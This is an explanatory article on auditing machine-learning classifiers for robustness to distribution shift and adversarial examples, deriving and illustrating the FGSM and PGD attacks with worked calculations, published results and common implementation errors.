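# Auditing machine-learning models for robustness to adversarial examples and distribution shift

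## What a robustness audit measures

A robustness audit measures how much accuracy a trained machine-learning model loses when its inputs change. The auditor scores the model on ordinary test data, then on an altered version of that data, and compares the results. Auditors compute some alterations from the model itself to reduce its accuracy as much as possible. Other alterations imitate conditions the model may meet in use, such as sensor noise, blur or a change of lighting. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, define robustness as a trained model's capacity to keep its predictions reliable under specified changes in its input data. On that definition, a model is robust only to particular changes, up to a particular size.

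### The model and its test set

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". It learns its rules from data rather than having a programmer write them. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes supervised learning as a process in which the model receives data along with the desired outputs and learns boundaries that group inputs with the same label. A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. A neural network uses a long series of arithmetic operations to turn that list into a probability for each label, and predicts the label with the highest probability. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic, which are called the model's parameters.

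A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. For a photograph of a cat, the loss is 0.11 if the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives a probability of 0.1. Training calculates how the loss would change with each parameter, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss.

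The same calculus can be applied to the input. The input gradient holds the parameters fixed and gives the rate at which the loss changes as each number in the image increases. Suppose the rate is +2 for one pixel's red value and −0.5 for its blue value. Raising the red by 0.01 then adds about 0.02 to the loss, and lowering the blue by 0.01 adds about 0.005. Anyone with access to the input gradient can therefore tell which way to change each pixel value to increase the loss.

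A model can memorise its training examples, so its accuracy on them is a poor guide to later performance. Developers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and use them as a test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Dalhousie University's *Train/validation/test splits & cross-validation* treats the examples as independent draws from a single unknown distribution, and the test result as an estimate for further draws from the same distribution. If a model gets 94% of 10,000 test images right, it will get 94% of the next 10,000 from the same source right, give or take about half a percentage point. This estimate does not cover images from a different camera or images that someone has tampered with.

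Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes two cases in which the training data differed from the data the model would meet in use. A startup developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men compared blood from patients with blood from healthy university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, and been useless on real patients. Another company trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector worked very well on test images from the engine but failed in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture. The test images had the same flaw as the training images, so accuracy on them could not reveal it.

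### Average case and worst case

Both are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Dive into Deep Learning distinguishes three kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for a given input does not. In label shift, some classes become more or less common. In concept shift, the meaning of a label changes. An audit that blurs test images and keeps their labels simulates only covariate shift, so it will not show the effect of a disease becoming rarer or doctors redefining it.

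An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered, within a set limit, so that the model gets it wrong. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, add that the term is meaningful only if the model classified the unaltered input correctly. High test accuracy does not protect a model against adversarial examples. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, points out that a model that predicts deaths in hospital can do well on held-out patients and still be highly susceptible to small deliberate changes in its input.

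The two kinds of test measure different quantities. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as an average. Draw a corruption c from a set of them, apply it to a test input x with correct label y, and record how often the model f still returns y:

average over c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

The corruption takes no account of the model. Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum over all small changes δ. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that minimum outside the probability, which taken literally describes one change shared by every input. Audits search afresh for each input, so the quantity they are after is

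P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ within the limit )

A deliberate change to an image can affect a model's output far more than random noise of the same size. A simple example is a model that multiplies each number in an image by a weight and adds up the results. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If every weight has the same size m, some positive and some negative, and an attacker moves each number by ε in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 3,072 × εm. If the direction is random for each number, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by about √3,072 × εm, or 55 × εm. The deliberate change therefore has about 55 times the effect, although each number moves by the same amount. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this reasoning in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to explain why noise is a weak substitute for an attack.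 They also trained a network on digits with random noise added to every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial examples they made against it.

Random testing can easily miss rare failures. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate average performance, but measuring worst-case performance requires a deliberate search for failures.

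### Two lines of research

Research on deliberate changes and research on accidental ones began separately. In an early example of evasion, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues noted in 2004 that spammers could beat simple filters by adding innocent words to their messages. The turning point for neural networks came in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered that networks with excellent test results would misclassify images only slightly different from ones they got right. On some datasets people could not see the difference. Szegedy's group found these images by using an optimisation algorithm to alter the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues recount that the same altered image often fooled several networks, including ones with different designs or training data. This made the errors hard to dismiss as a quirk of one training run.

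The study of corrupted inputs is older in speech recognition than in image recognition. Street noise, chatter and wind are everyday problems for speech recognition, and researchers have had noisy test recordings since at least 2000. Hendrycks and Dietterich review the comparable work on images. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues made Google's image-recognition service fail by adding impulse noise, which is scattered wrong-coloured pixels. Dodge and Karam found that people did better than networks on noisy and blurred pictures, even when the networks had extra training on noise or blur. Geirhos and colleagues found that extra training on one corruption did not help networks with others. Each of these studies used its own distortions, and Hendrycks and Dietterich published a standard set in 2019 partly to end this.

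### What the attacker may do

An adversarial test needs a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker who may replace the whole picture can always get a different label.

An attacker may want the model to output any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). For a malware detector, the only error that matters may be labelling a malicious program as harmless. Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker can read its parameters and gradients. A black-box attacker cannot, but may be able to send it queries and see the probabilities or at least the labels it returns. Carlini and colleagues advise auditors to assume that the attacker has full knowledge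 of how the defence works, following the cryptographers' principle that a design's security should not depend on keeping the design secret. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box one, but the reverse does not hold.

Audits usually limit the size of the change an attacker may make to an input. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size allowed, and a norm is the rule for measuring it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

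A common budget for small colour images is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which the software then divides by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. This budget therefore lets the attacker change the red, green and blue values of every pixel by up to eight steps each, about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 100 may be set anywhere from 92 to 108. A value of 3 can't go below 0, because the result must still be a valid image.

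A robustness figure is close to meaningless without both its norm and its ε, because the size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. Moving all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a smaller ℓ2 norm of 1, but its ℓ∞ norm is also 1, about 32 times the 8/255 budget.

### The audit in five steps

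Whichever kind of alteration the auditor chooses, the procedure is the same. The numbers below are invented, for a test set of 1,000 images.

1. Measure clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. It gets 940 right, so clean accuracy is 94.0%.
2. Alter the inputs and keep the labels. Here an attack with ε = 8/255 runs on every image.
3. Score the model again. It gets 520 of the altered images right, or 52.0%.
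4. Compute the accuracy drop, clean accuracy minus accuracy on the altered inputs: 94.0 − 52.0 = 42.0 percentage points.
5. Compare the drop with a threshold. If the auditor tolerates 30 points, the model fails.

If the auditor instead blurs the same 1,000 images and the model gets 815 right, accuracy drops by 12.5 points and the model passes. Both verdicts can be correct because they concern different changes to the images.

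Research papers often report an attack success rate instead of an accuracy drop. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) defines it as the fraction of initially correct inputs on which the attack succeeds. In the example, that is 420 out of 940, or 44.7%, which is also the relative accuracy drop. The same result is a drop of 42.0 percentage points when measured over all 1,000 images, including the 60 that the model misclassified before the attack.

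### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

An adversarial audit aims to measure robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every perturbation in the budget. This measure takes the worst case over perturbations but averages over images. Jung and Szyller object that a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack. To find such weak points, they gave wrong labels to 1% of a model's training images, chosen because they lay near a decision boundary, and then tried to make the model classify them correctly. With a budget of 8/255, they succeeded on 91.1% of the images whose wrong labels the model had learned, compared with an ordinary attack success rate of 36.8%. The comparison is uneven because they chose fragile images and directed the attack towards the true label, but it does show that a model can have some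 very fragile points that an average doesn't reveal.

Nobody can normally compute robust accuracy by checking everything. With ε = 8/255 each colour value has up to 17 permitted settings, and a 32 × 32 image has 3,072 values, which makes roughly 10^3780 candidate images. So auditors run an attack, an algorithm that tries a tiny selection of promising candidates, and count the images that survive. This yields an inequality:

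accuracy under any one attack ≥ robust accuracy

This follows from how each image is counted. If the model is right for every perturbation in the budget, the image counts towards both robust accuracy and accuracy under attack. If the model is wrong for some perturbation, the image does not count towards robust accuracy, but it still counts towards accuracy under attack unless the attack finds a perturbation that works. Although an attack can miss adversarial examples, any it finds are real, because the auditor runs the model on the altered image and sees the wrong label. This assumes that the software keeps every change within the budget. A bug that allows changes larger than ε would break the inequality. Doldo and colleagues accordingly treat every attack result as an upper bound, which stronger attacks make tighter.

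Suppose the auditor in the example above had first tried a weaker attack, which left accuracy at 78.0%. The model would have passed, with a drop of 16 points. The stronger attack lowered accuracy to 52.0%, and the model failed at the same threshold. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 52.0% and could be much lower. Trying more attacks can lower this upper bound but never raise it, so it can overturn a pass but not a failure.

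*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes common attacks as a tractable stand-in for the true worst-case risk, and warns that a model can end up doing well only against those attacks. As evidence, the paper reports that gradient-free attacks cut the accuracy of several recently proposed defences to nearly zero.

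## The one-step gradient attack, FGSM

Of the roughly 10^3780 images within a budget of 8/255, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) tries one. It moves every number in the input by the full budget, up or down, in whichever direction the input gradient gives for a higher loss:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original input, L is the loss for the correct label, and ∇ₓL is the input gradient. The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0.

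### Where the formula comes from

Write g for the input gradient and δ for the change to the input. For small changes, each feature adds its rate times its change to the loss:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

This linear approximation assumes that the loss keeps the slope it has at x. An ℓ∞ budget limits each δᵢ separately to the range from −ε to ε, so the attacker can maximise each term on its own. The largest possible value of gᵢδᵢ is ε|gᵢ|, at δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ). The total increase is ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A feature with a tiny rate moves as far as one with a large rate, because moving it doesn't reduce how far the others can move. If the rate is exactly zero, the sign is zero and the feature stays where it is, as *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) specifies.

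FGSM uses the sign of the gradient when the budget is set in the ℓ∞ norm. Under an ℓ2 budget, a large change to one feature leaves less of the budget for the others, and the best change is proportional to the gradient itself, δ = εg/‖g‖₂. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a widely used attack library, calls both versions FGSM, so a reader cannot tell from the name alone which norm an auditor used.

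FGSM takes little compute. A forward pass runs the network and gives the loss, and a backward pass then works back through the same arithmetic to give the rates for all the inputs at once. Estimating 3,072 rates by nudging one number at a time would take 3,072 extra forward passes. Scoring the altered image takes one more forward pass, as it would for any attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM is designed for speed rather than for finding the best perturbation. On a curved loss, one long step can miss adversarial examples that several short steps would find.

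### A calculation by hand

Logistic regression is a classifier with two labels. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant b to get a score, and predicts label 1 if the score is positive. With weights w = (2, −1, 0.5, −1.5) and b = 0, the input x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3) has a score of 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.45 = 0.75, which the model converts to a probability of 0.68 for label 1. The correct label is 1, so the prediction is right, with a loss of 0.39.

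For label 1, the input gradient is −(1 − 0.68) × w. FGSM therefore lowers the features with positive weights and raises those with negative weights.

| Feature | Weight | Gradient | Original value | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.64 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −1 | +0.32 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.16 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | −1.5 | +0.48 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Score | | | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

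The weights' absolute values add up to ‖w‖₁ = 5, so the score falls by 5ε. It is still positive at ε = 0.1 but negative at ε = 0.2, where the label is wrong. The label changes at ε = 0.75/5 = 0.15, and no perturbation below that budget can change it. FGSM is exact here because the loss rises whenever the score falls, and no other change within the budget lowers the score further. For logistic regression, accuracy under FGSM is therefore the true robust accuracy, not just an upper bound.

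If the auditor instead moves each feature by ±ε at random, some of the effects cancel, and the typical (root-mean-square) change in the score is ε‖w‖₂. Since ‖w‖₂ is √7.5, or about 2.74, the typical change at ε = 0.2 is 0.55, compared with 1.0 for FGSM. Only two of the 16 possible combinations of signs make the model give the wrong label.

The gap is less than twofold with four features, but it widens as features are added. For n equal weights, the ratio of ‖w‖₁ to ‖w‖₂ is n/√n = √n, which explains the factor of 55 in the previous section. The ratio is 2 for four features, 28 for a 28 × 28-pixel digit image, and 388 for a 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph. Unequal weights reduce it, in this example from 2 to 1.83.

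### The 2014 experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM in 2014 and first tried it on models like the one above. They trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. This ε allows each pixel to change by a quarter of the range from black to white. That is a large change, but they defended it for MNIST, arguing that nearly every pixel is either ink or blank and that people can still read the altered digits.

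Models for all ten digits were attacked with the same budget. A softmax classifier, which extends logistic regression to more than two labels, misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, a neural network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a maxout network misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1. The photographs had been rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this 0.1 is not a tenth of the ordinary pixel range.

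The noise-trained network in the previous section, which had an error rate of 86.2%, was one of two controls. Its training noise moved every pixel by either +ε or −ε. The other control, trained with noise drawn evenly from between −ε and ε, had an error rate of 90.4%, no better than with ordinary training. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%, although a model can learn to resist FGSM and remain open to other attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) repeated the comparison on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Under FGSM with ε = 16/255, a network trained with random ±ε noise scored 32.7%, and one trained without it scored 36.7%. Random changes have an average effect of zero on a linear score, so training on them seldom exposes the network to a harmful one.

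### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers choose nearly linear units because they make training easier. If the loss is close to linear around an image, thousands of small changes add up as they do in logistic regression, and an attack derived from a linear approximation should work, as FGSM did. They found further support by testing a radial basis function network, a strongly non-linear model that gives confident answers only near particular points. FGSM made it misclassify 55.4% of digits, but the network's average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%.

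Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the assumption directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible images into regions and applies one linear formula within each. Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line crosses from one region to another. They ran it on the line from an image to its misclassified FGSM version, and on a line of the same length in a random direction.

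Many regions lay between the image and its FGSM version, whereas the two would lie in the same region if the strict form of the linear explanation were true. In one set of normally trained networks, the FGSM line passed through a median of 1.36 times as many regions as the random line. Crossing many regions would not matter much if neighbouring formulas were nearly the same, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients further along the line. The gradients differed by more than 250% on average.

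So these networks are not close to linear over the length of the attack. FGSM can still succeed because the signs of the rates can persist while their sizes change a great deal, and Goodfellow and colleagues had pointed out that the step only has to point roughly along the gradient and be long enough. Another of Sotoudeh and Thakur's results is harder to reconcile with the linearity explanation. Networks trained to withstand attacks had up to five times fewer regions along these lines, which makes them more linear than ordinary networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether that linearity causes their robustness.

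### Coding errors that change the result

FGSM takes only a few lines of code. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 attack implementations and found that five software libraries gave similar results for FGSM. Results for more elaborate attacks varied between implementations. One attack scored 90.9% of the best achievable result in its inventors' code but 26% in another library, which restarted it five times by default and so used up the attack's allowance of model runs. With FGSM, mistakes are more likely in the surrounding code than in the attack itself.

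The commonest trap is the scale of ε. Many networks take normalised inputs, for which software subtracts the average pixel value and divides by the standard deviation. Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software, handles this correctly for a small MNIST network. The code converts each image back to the 0-to-1 scale, takes the step there, and normalises the result again. The gradient needs no conversion, because dividing by a positive number does not change its sign. The accuracies on 10,000 test digits are:

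| ε | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.12% | 96.05% | 87.43% | 71.08% | 48.59% | 27.18% | 14.11% |

The standard deviation is 0.3081, so an auditor who added 0.25 to the normalised image instead would move the pixels by only 0.25 × 0.3081 = 0.077. Going by the table, accuracy would then be between 87% and 96%, and a model that really scores 27% might pass.

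An auditor can work on the normalised scale as long as they convert ε. A tutorial for Captum, a library for examining neural networks, uses images normalised with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its ε of 0.15 is a pixel change of 0.075, or about 19/255. On about 500 CIFAR-10 images, the tutorial's model has an accuracy of 57.2% without perturbation, 52.1% with blur and 3.0% with FGSM. The tutorial's code for another attack, PGD, mistakenly passes an unnormalised image to a network that expects a normalised one, so part of any change in the prediction could come from the wrong scale. Papers also use different units for ε. Kurakin and colleagues write ε = 16 for what others write as 16/255. For tables of network traffic and web addresses, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) uses budgets of up to 0.3 standard deviations of each feature.

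After the step, the code has to clip values to the valid range. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, with a value of 0, and without clipping FGSM would push many of them to −0.25. No real image can contain negative pixel values, so the audit would overstate the model's weakness. Clipping to the wrong range is just as bad. If the code clips a normalised MNIST image to between 0 and 1, white strokes drop from 1 to 0.44 on the pixel scale, a change far outside the budget.

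During training, dropout switches off a random share of a network's units on each pass. Inkawhich's tutorial uses a network that drops 25% of units at one point and 50% at another, and it turns dropout off before testing. If dropout stays on, the gradient comes from one random version of the network and the prediction from another. Clean accuracy is then usually too low, and accuracy under attack changes from run to run.

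The auditor also has to choose whether to compute the loss with the true label or the predicted one. If the model already misclassifies an image, a step away from the predicted label may change the prediction to the correct one. The example audit in the previous section had 60 such images out of 1,000, so using predicted labels could inflate accuracy under attack by up to 6 points. Inkawhich's code avoids this by counting those images as failures and attacking only the rest, for which the predicted and true labels are the same.

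Kurakin and colleagues nevertheless recommend computing the FGSM gradient with the predicted label instead of the true one, because of an effect they call label leaking. Their ImageNet network, trained on FGSM examples, classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM images. The true label had shaped the perturbation, and the network had learned to recognise the resulting pattern. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect without true labels, so changing the label may not prevent it. Accuracy above the clean figure always means that something is wrong with the test, because the attack is allowed to leave an image unchanged.

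*Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) gives the formula for FGSM without the sign function. In the worked example with ε = 0.2, that version would lower the score only to 0.27, and the label would stay correct. The same report warns that a good robustness result may only reflect a weak implementation of the attack. An auditor can catch several of these errors by checking that accuracy at ε = 0 equals clean accuracy and that the largest change on the pixel scale never exceeds ε.

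### Models without usable gradients

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.70, raising a feature from 0.60 to 0.61 has no effect, while raising it from 0.69 to 0.71 can abruptly change the prediction. Random forests and XGBoost, two popular methods for tabular data, combine many such trees. Their output is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and FGSM would leave the input unchanged. Accuracy would therefore not drop, even if the model were vulnerable to other attacks.

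An auditor can get around this with a surrogate model, a second model whose gradients stand in for the missing ones. The auditor trains a logistic regression or neural network on the same task, runs FGSM on it, and feeds the altered inputs to the trees. This relies on adversarial examples transferring between models. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), a decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the MNIST adversarial examples made on a logistic regression. The tree's misclassification rate ranged from 47.20% to 89.29%, depending on the model used to make the examples.

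An auditor without the training data can query the target model and train a surrogate on its predictions. This worked poorly when the target was a decision tree. Papernot and colleagues' neural-network surrogates agreed with the tree on 49% to 63% of test digits, compared with 77% to 89% for other kinds of target. Their logistic-regression surrogates agreed with the tree on only 34% to 42%.

The adversarial examples that an auditor finds this way are still real, but the attack is weaker because the surrogate's gradient may point the wrong way for the target. Kurakin and colleagues found that even between two ImageNet networks of identical design, trained from different random starting points, only 56% of the FGSM examples that fooled the first also fooled the second. The result also depends partly on which surrogate the auditor happens to use. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*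 (2021) found that two surrogates trained in the same way agreed only about 80% of the time on whether an example would transfer. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) also reports that the success of transferred attacks varies widely on tabular data. A small accuracy drop under a surrogate attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, while a large one still counts fully against the model.

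Estimating the gradient from the trees' own outputs can make a model look more robust than it is. Rajhans and Khawarev tried this with ZOO, an attack that nudges each feature and measures the change in the loss. On an XGBoost detector of phishing sites, accuracy under attack averaged 98.0% over all their budgets, compared with 98.1% on clean data. Using ten times as many steps made no difference, because small nudges rarely crossed a threshold in the trees. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss, cut the average to 36.2%.

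*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) describes an exact attack on tree ensembles that encodes all the trees as a mixed integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver then finds the smallest change that alters the label, but this can take up to an hour for one input. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) compared faster approximate attacks with this exact method, and the changes found by the approximate attacks were 4 to 14 times larger in the ℓ∞ norm. If the smallest harmful change to an input is 0.02 and a fast attack finds one of 0.08, an audit that uses the fast attack at ε = 0.05 would wrongly count that input as robust.

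## The repeated gradient attack, PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces FGSM's single long step with many short ones and recomputes the input gradient before each, so it can change direction where the loss curves. This takes more compute, since 100 steps need 100 forward and backward passes per image. Gradient descent minimizes a function, so PGD applies it to the negative of the loss to increase the loss.

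The basic iterative method, an earlier version from 2016, starts from the unaltered image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started from a random point nearby instead, and their version became the standard attack for testing robustness. The two are so similar that Carlini and colleagues see little use in running both.

### The algorithm

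The auditor chooses a budget ε, a step size α, a number of steps and a number of restarts. For each image, an ℓ∞ attack runs as follows.

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every number in the image, and clip the result to the valid range.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, using the true label.
3. Move every number by α, up or down, according to the sign of its gradient.
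4. Project the result back into the budget. Any number that is now more than ε from its original value returns to the nearest allowed value.
5. Clip every number to the valid range again.
6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 for the chosen number of steps.
7. Go back to line 1 with a new random start, until all the restarts are done.
8. Count the image as robust only if no run produced a wrong label.

Lines 2 to 5 make up one update:

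xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, and Π is the projection and clipping. Suppose a red value starts at 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. If it has reached 107 and the next step takes it to 109, the projection returns it to 108.

The projection finds the closest point inside the budget, so its formula depends on the norm. With δ for the total change to the image so far, the two common versions are:

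- ℓ∞: δᵢ ← max(−ε, min(ε, δᵢ)), for each number separately
- ℓ2: δ ← δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂), for all the numbers together

For a change of (0.3, 0.4) and a budget of 0.25, the ℓ∞ projection cuts both entries to 0.25. The ℓ2 length of the change is 0.5, twice the budget, so the ℓ2 projection halves it to (0.15, 0.2) and keeps its direction. Under an ℓ2 budget, the step in line 3 becomes αg/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient, as in the ℓ2 version of FGSM. Clipping after the projection can't break either budget, because the original pixel values are already in the valid range, so clipping to that range can only move a value closer to its original.

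### An adversarial example that FGSM misses

A single number is enough to show the effect of curvature. Let the margin m be the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so that the label is wrong when m is negative. Suppose that a change δ to the input gives

m(δ) = 1 − 6δ + 6δ², with |δ| ≤ 1

At δ = 0 the margin is 1 and its slope is −6, so increasing δ initially lowers the margin. FGSM takes the full step to δ = 1, where the margin is 1 − 6 + 6 = 1 again and the label is still right. The label is wrong only for δ between about 0.21 and 0.79, an interval FGSM skips. A PGD step of 0.25 gives m = 1 − 1.5 + 0.375 = −0.125, a wrong label. The next step reaches δ = 0.5, where the margin has its minimum of −0.5 and the slope is zero, so the attack stays there.

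PGD doesn't succeed with every step size, though. The table starts each run at δ = 0.

| Step size | Values of δ | Margins | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01, 0.02, … 0.10 after ten steps | falls to 0.46 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, … | −0.125, −0.5, −0.5, … | wrong |
| 0.4 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, … | −0.44, 0.04, −0.44, 0.04, … | alternates |
| 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | right |

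Ten steps of 0.01 are too few, but 22 would have been enough. With a step size of 0.4, the attack finds a wrong label on the first step and then moves in and out of the interval. After 20 steps it is at 0.8, where the label is right, so software that checks only the final image would count this input as robust. Checking the label after every step is safer. With a step size of 1, the attack never succeeds from δ = 0, but it can from a random start. From δ = −0.6, for example, one step reaches 0.4, which is inside the interval.

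FGSM would have succeeded here with a budget of 0.5, because its step would have ended at the minimum, but it fails with a budget of 1. Robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, since every change allowed at 0.5 is also allowed at 1. Carlini and colleagues therefore tell auditors to check that attacks succeed more often as the budget grows, and that a repeated attack does better than a single-step one. If either check fails, that suggests a fault in the attack.

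Real networks can score far higher under FGSM than under PGD. Mądry and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks of different sizes on FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255. The networks scored 90.9% and 95.1% under FGSM, so an auditor using only that attack would have passed both, but PGD with only seven steps reduced both scores to 0.0%. The FGSM scores were higher than the clean ones, so label leaking had inflated them, and curvature doesn't fully explain the gap.

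### The min-max problem

PGD is an attempt to solve one half of a problem that Mądry and colleagues put at the centre of their paper:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, and δ ranges over every change in the budget. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is training, a search for parameters that keep even this worst-case loss low. In an audit the parameters are fixed, so only the inner problem remains.

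In adversarial training, the developer runs PGD on each batch of training images to increase the loss, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this if the attack finds the exact maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for PGD on a ReLU network, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' training runs.

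"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports on an MNIST network trained against PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.3, using 40 steps of 0.01. An ordinary network of the same design scored 99.2% on clean digits and 6.4% under FGSM. The adversarially trained network was far more accurate under attack, but its accuracy depended on the attack's strength.

| Attack on the MNIST network | Steps | Restarts | Accuracy |
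|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The accuracy drop is 3.2 points under FGSM and 9.5 points under the strongest PGD setting. The CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8/255, scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. An ordinary network of the same design scored 95.2% on clean images but 3.5% under the 20-step attack, so the gain in robustness came with a loss of about eight points of clean accuracy. These results date from 2017, and later attacks have lowered both networks' scores.

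### Choosing the settings

**Steps.** An attack with too few steps can make a fragile model look robust. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of features for a simple classifier. They counted an image as surviving if its correct class still scored above the class that had originally come second. For ViT-B/16, 60.1% of the correctly classified images survived 10 steps, but only 8.4% survived 200. Between 10 and 200 steps, survival fell by at least 20 percentage points for 17 of the 42 encoders, but by only 2.0 points for DINO ViT-S/16.

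Survival after 10 steps did not predict which encoders would collapse (the rank correlation was −0.006). A better predictor was the extra drop in margin from using 10 steps instead of one, relative to the drop predicted by the gradient at the clean image. Its rank correlation with the later loss was 0.811. Such a predictor is useful because going from 10 to 200 steps raised the computing time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours. An auditor with time to run long attacks on only 11 encoders would have found 11 of the 17 fragile ones by choosing those with the largest relative extra drop, but only five by choosing those with the best 10-step survival.

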